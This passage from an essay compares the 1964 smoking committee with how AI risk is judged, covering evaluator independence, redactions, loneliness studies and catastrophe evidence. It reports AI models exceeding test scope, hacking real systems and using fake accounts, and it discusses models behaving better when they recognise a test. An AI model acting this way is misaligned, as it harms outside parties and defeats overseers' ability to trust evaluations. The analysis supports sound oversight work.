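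But a veto for AI companies would carry larger risks than the tobacco industry's did in 1962. One trade association represented the tobacco companies, while Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for advanced AI in 2025. If each could strike five people from a list of 155, they could remove up to 60. Even without coordinating, each might remove whoever had criticised its own products. Oweke notes that industry pays for much AI research, so scientists who hoped to serve might also avoid criticising the companies.

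An industry veto over members might also add less authority to the verdict than it did in 1964, when the Committee clearly found against the industry's interests. It is harder to tell which verdict would benefit AI companies. Several of their leaders have warned of catastrophe, and Bengio told the Security Council that many people suspect such warnings are a "marketing stunt". If a panel approved by the companies found that AI was extremely dangerous, sceptics could say that it had advertised the product's power, and if it found little danger, other critics could say that the companies had chosen it to reach that finding.

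Any veto would therefore need limits that Terry did not set. Each company should be able to reject only a small, fixed number of candidates, and the panel should publish who rejected whom and why. Publishing this would embarrass a company that rejected a respected critic, though it might also embarrass the candidate.

### Choosing the names or cutting the text

Companies can influence an assessment both before and after it is written. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Outsiders would therefore examine the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it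 can require narrow redactions.

METR used this access to assess how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The report included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

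The arrangement did allow METR to publish a disagreement that a company with a real veto could have blocked. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Readers of the 1964 report could study the Committee's tables and find its mistakes, including the error about percentages, but the report did not record who had struck which candidates from the list. METR's readers know that Anthropic removed evidence, but they cannot repeat the reasoning from that evidence to the conclusion. They have to trust METR, so it matters a great deal who chose METR.

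Anthropic decides which organisations to invite as evaluators, which gives it more control over who is chosen than the Tobacco Institute ever had, though it says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they are evaluating. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face was also in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators itself and requiring companies to admit them.

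The power to redact a panel's report is more tempting for a company to misuse than the power to veto panel members, because the company can see which passages hurt it but can only guess what a candidate will conclude. Some redaction is still necessary, since a public report should not explain how to defeat a security system or copy a training method. As a safeguard, a second group of outsiders could read the full report and state publicly whether the deleted passages support its conclusions.

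OpenAI's terms also give it control over timing. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A three-month delay to the Committee's report would have changed little in the evidence on lung cancer. But if the length of tasks AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it would grow by roughly 35 to 70 per cent in three months, and the model under assessment might no longer be the company's most capable.

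## Could the Committee's way of judging evidence be used on AI risk?

The Committee always started from an association between an exposure and a disease. A panel on AI risk could apply the same method to harms that AI may already be causing, because researchers can compare people who use AI with people who don't. But such panels also have to judge the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, and the method is much harder to apply to those because there are no cases to compare.

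### Do AI companions make young people lonely?

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. The researchers did not conclude that AI caused the loneliness. They wrote that lonely people might turn to AI, that AI might change people's social lives, or that something else might explain the link.

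The survey is weakest on the temporal relationship, because it measured loneliness and AI use at the same time. In the retrospective studies of smoking, most patients had started smoking decades before their cancer appeared, but a 17-year-old may have been lonely for years before she first talked to a chatbot. To find out which came first, researchers would have to measure loneliness in people who do not yet use AI companions and question them again every few months. If those who later took up a companion were already lonelier, the companions could not have caused that part of the difference.

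Strength is also a problem, and Gault gives no figure for it. Suppose 40 per cent of companion users are lonely, compared with 25 per cent of everyone else, a ratio of 1.6. Having few close friends could produce this ratio even if AI did no harm. Suppose 60 per cent of people with few close friends are lonely, compared with 20 per cent of other people, and half of companion users have few close friends, compared with one in eight non-users. Then 40 per cent of users and 25 per cent of non-users would be lonely.

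Better data might not help much, because loneliness is so common. If a quarter of people who don't use AI companions are lonely, the rate among users can be at most four times as high, even if every user is lonely. Lung cancer was rare among non-smokers, so the rate among smokers could be ten or more times as high. The Committee's best argument, that no rival cause could be strong enough to explain the difference, is therefore much weaker for any harm that many people suffer anyway.

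One team covered all 16 countries in a single survey, so a flaw in the questions would affect every country. To judge the link consistent, a panel would want other researchers to find it in other ways. It would also want to know who paid for the survey. The title of Gallup's launch page names Pinterest, a social media company, alongside the hospital.

Specificity is more useful here than it was for smoking. Loneliness was also more common among young people who often talked online with strangers or online-only friends, and people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. AI companions may therefore be one sign of a social life that has moved online rather than a separate cause of loneliness. Coherence does not settle whether they cause loneliness, because it is plausible both that chatbots crowd out friends and that people without friends seek out chatbots.

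### A trial the Committee could not have run

Nobody could have run a proper trial of smoking and lung cancer, because it would have taken decades and exposed people to a suspected poison. AI's effect on loneliness is easier to test, because loneliness can change within weeks and researchers can ask people to stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day.

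The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Random assignment deals with both the question of which came first and the constitutional hypothesis, because people with any trait, known or unknown, should end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers.

This is better evidence of cause than the Committee had for any disease, but it concerns a different exposure. Most participants (84.4 per cent) used AI most often for productivity, not companionship. Some said that without AI they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. That could explain how using AI to write emails makes someone lonelier, but it is weak evidence about a teenager who treats a chatbot as a friend and might lose some comfort by giving it up.

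The effect was also uncertain. If giving up AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a hundred. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so some may have felt better because they expected to. The gap was larger two weeks after people had gone back to AI (β = −0.16), though one might expect it to shrink. Perhaps the participants had kept up their new habits, but another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on that explanation.

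On this evidence, a panel could say about AI companions roughly what the Committee said about cancer of the oesophagus, that an association exists but the data are not enough to tell whether it is causal. A trial in which young people gave up companion apps could provide better evidence within months. It would have to be quick, because the apps keep changing. Cigarettes changed little during the ten years that Doll and Hill followed British doctors, but the results of a ten-year study of chatbots would apply to products that nobody used any more.

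### When there are no cases to count

For a catastrophe such as an AI system escaping human control and causing mass deaths, there are no death rates to compare between exposed and unexposed people. The five criteria therefore lose their original meaning, although most have a partial counterpart.

| Criterion | What it would need for loneliness | Nearest counterpart for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
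| Consistency | Different teams find the link in different ways | Models from different companies behave alike in tests |
| Strength | Companion users are lonely far more often than similar people | Novices with a model do far better at a dangerous task than novices without it |
| Specificity | The link is with AI companions, not with all online contact | Hardly any |
| Temporal relationship | AI use comes before the loneliness | A behaviour appears only after a particular change in training |
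| Coherence | Other facts about friendship fit | What is known about how models work fits the predicted route to disaster |

The absence of catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions, meaning actions its developers did not intend, was very low. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten weeks without a catastrophe would, on their own, rule out only a chance of disaster above about 26 per cent a week. Ruling out a chance of 1 per cent a year would take almost 300 years without a catastrophe. METR therefore had to rely mostly on other evidence.

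Researchers can count lesser misbehaviour instead. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 35 per cent. The rate also comes from unusual conditions, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

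These incidents resemble the abnormal cells that Auerbach found in smokers' airways. The Committee could connect those cells with cancer because Auerbach had also examined men who had died of it. Nobody has examined an AI catastrophe, so nobody knows which kinds of misbehaviour lead to one, or how often.

Any such count also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company found three cases but missed a fourth, because nobody knew that the set of transcripts containing it belonged in the search. After discovering the omission, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, which is reassuring about that kind of incident.

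Consistency is easier to test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Applying one method to all four companies makes it easier to spot a problem peculiar to one. But any mistake METR made would affect all four results, and companies that train their models in similar ways may share the same hidden fault. The Committee faced the same difficulty with Fisher's proposal, because a common cause of smoking and lung cancer would also have produced consistent results.

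AI researchers have a great advantage over the Committee, because they can experiment on the kind of system they are worried about. They can deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether their tests catch it. But the result may not carry over to models that misbehave without anyone intending it, just as results from mice that inhaled smoke may not carry over to people.

### Better behaviour or better test-taking?

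The closest thing to a confounder in this field is a model's awareness that it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they had realised they were in a test.

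Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs when it recognises that it is being tested, and in 20 per cent when it does not. If an old version recognises 10 per cent of tests and a new version recognises 90 per cent, the old version will misbehave in 18.1 per cent of test runs and the new one in 2.9 per cent. The new version looks about six times safer, but it would misbehave just as often as the old one outside the test.

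Researchers can handle this as the smoking researchers handled town and country, by comparing the two versions only in runs where neither recognised the test. In this example, both would misbehave in 20 per cent of those runs. But researchers can sort runs only by the awareness they can detect, and a model that recognises a test without showing it is like a smoker with Fisher's unknown gene. Cornfield's argument still helps a little. For awareness alone to explain the difference in misbehaviour, the shares of tests that the two versions fail to recognise must differ by at least as large a factor as their rates of misbehaviour. If the new version misbehaved a hundred times less often, it would have to recognise at least 99 per cent of tests.

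### Why METR agreed with Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic argued that an AI catastrophe was unlikely, although it had no cases to count. For misalignment, its *Risk Report* (2026) bases this argument on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that awareness of testing might be more common than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page report, notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

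Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They described their review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

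The doubt about detection matters because passing a safety test is weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would probably pass too. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a sound model passes the safety tests 95 per cent of the time. A pass should reduce the suspicion to about 1 per cent if a dangerous model would pass only 10 per cent of the time, but only to about 8.6 per cent if a dangerous model would pass 80 per cent of the time.

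The remaining argument, from limited ability, is sound for now but will not last. The Committee's verdict on smoking still holds because lungs have not changed since 1964, but a verdict that a model is too weak to do much harm has to be checked again for each stronger model, and fewer tests are hard enough for this. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged from the available evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The same blogger reports that by August, Anthropic's best tests of research ability had also become so easy that they no longer separated one model from the next.

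More than once, METR has treated agreeing with a conclusion as separate from approving of the argument for it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This resembles the Committee's practice of accepting a study's data while judging its author's interpretation separately. But the Committee could usually go back to tables of deaths, whereas METR wrote in November that much of the redacted evidence on how fast AI was accelerating research at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

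### What does "very unlikely" mean?

The 1964 report did not explain how "a major cause" differed from "a significant factor", and words for probability cause similar trouble in reports on AI risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives such words fixed meanings, so that "unlikely" means a chance of at most 33 per cent and "very unlikely" at most 10 per cent. The International AI Safety Report mostly uses ordinary prose to describe the strength of the evidence and the gaps in it. Governments that act early may choose useless measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late. Bengio and his colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", and the Committee faced the same choice over heart disease.

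A fixed scale would make reports easier to compare, but it would not show whether the numbers were well founded. Anthropic offers four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the new models, and its tests of them. Suppose each of the four is twice as likely to look reassuring if the model is sound as it is if the model is misaligned. If they are independent, someone who starts at even odds reaches odds of 16 to 1 that the model is sound, which leaves a 6 per cent chance of misalignment. If all four depend on the same mistaken assumption, they count as one, and the chance is still 33 per cent. In this example, the choice between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" on the climate panel's scale depends entirely on a judgment about independence.

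Climate science is an encouraging comparison in one respect, because its panels also make judgments about a future nobody has seen. But climate scientists can test their models against physics and more than a century of temperature records. People who forecast AI catastrophe can draw on trends in AI ability and a growing list of incidents, but they have no tested theory that connects either to a disaster. For now, a panel on AI could adopt the climate panels' vocabulary, but it would find it harder to justify the same confidence.

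### The trouble with a famous success

A more general objection to learning from the Committee is that people remember it because it was right. If twenty panels each had an even chance of reaching the correct verdict, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and historians could then praise its procedures. A single case chosen because it succeeded gives almost no evidence of how often such panels are right.

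The Committee also had a fairly easy question. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about ten, which few causes of disease do, and several earlier reviews had reached nearly the same answer under different rules. The same ten men also considered nicotine, with the same veto, secrecy and unanimity, and called it a habit rather than an addiction, a judgment the Surgeon General later reversed.

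The reasoning itself can also mislead. For years, studies consistently found less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause. The hormone use came before the disease, the difference was often large, and it fitted what doctors knew about cholesterol. Many doctors prescribed hormones partly to protect the heart, and a panel applying the five criteria in 1995 could easily have concluded that hormones had this effect. In 2002, a large American trial found slightly more heart disease among women taking a combination of oestrogen and progestin than among women taking a placebo. One likely reason for the earlier results is that women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better off.

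The objection doesn't apply to part of the Committee's work, because readers can check that part without knowing whether smoking causes lung cancer. Cornfield's inequality is algebra, and the calculation about men who did not answer questionnaires would have been just as sensible if smoking had turned out to be harmless. The rules for selecting members can't be checked this way. To learn whether a veto or a ban on declared opinions makes panels more accurate, someone would have to list many panels before looking at their results, then compare those that used the rules with those that did not.

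Even that would be difficult for AI catastrophes. Suppose one panel puts the chance of disaster in the next ten years at 5 per cent, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and nothing happens. Both would claim to have been right. The first panel gave a decade without disaster a probability of 95 per cent and the second gave it 99.9 per cent, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.05, which is very weak evidence that its estimate was better.
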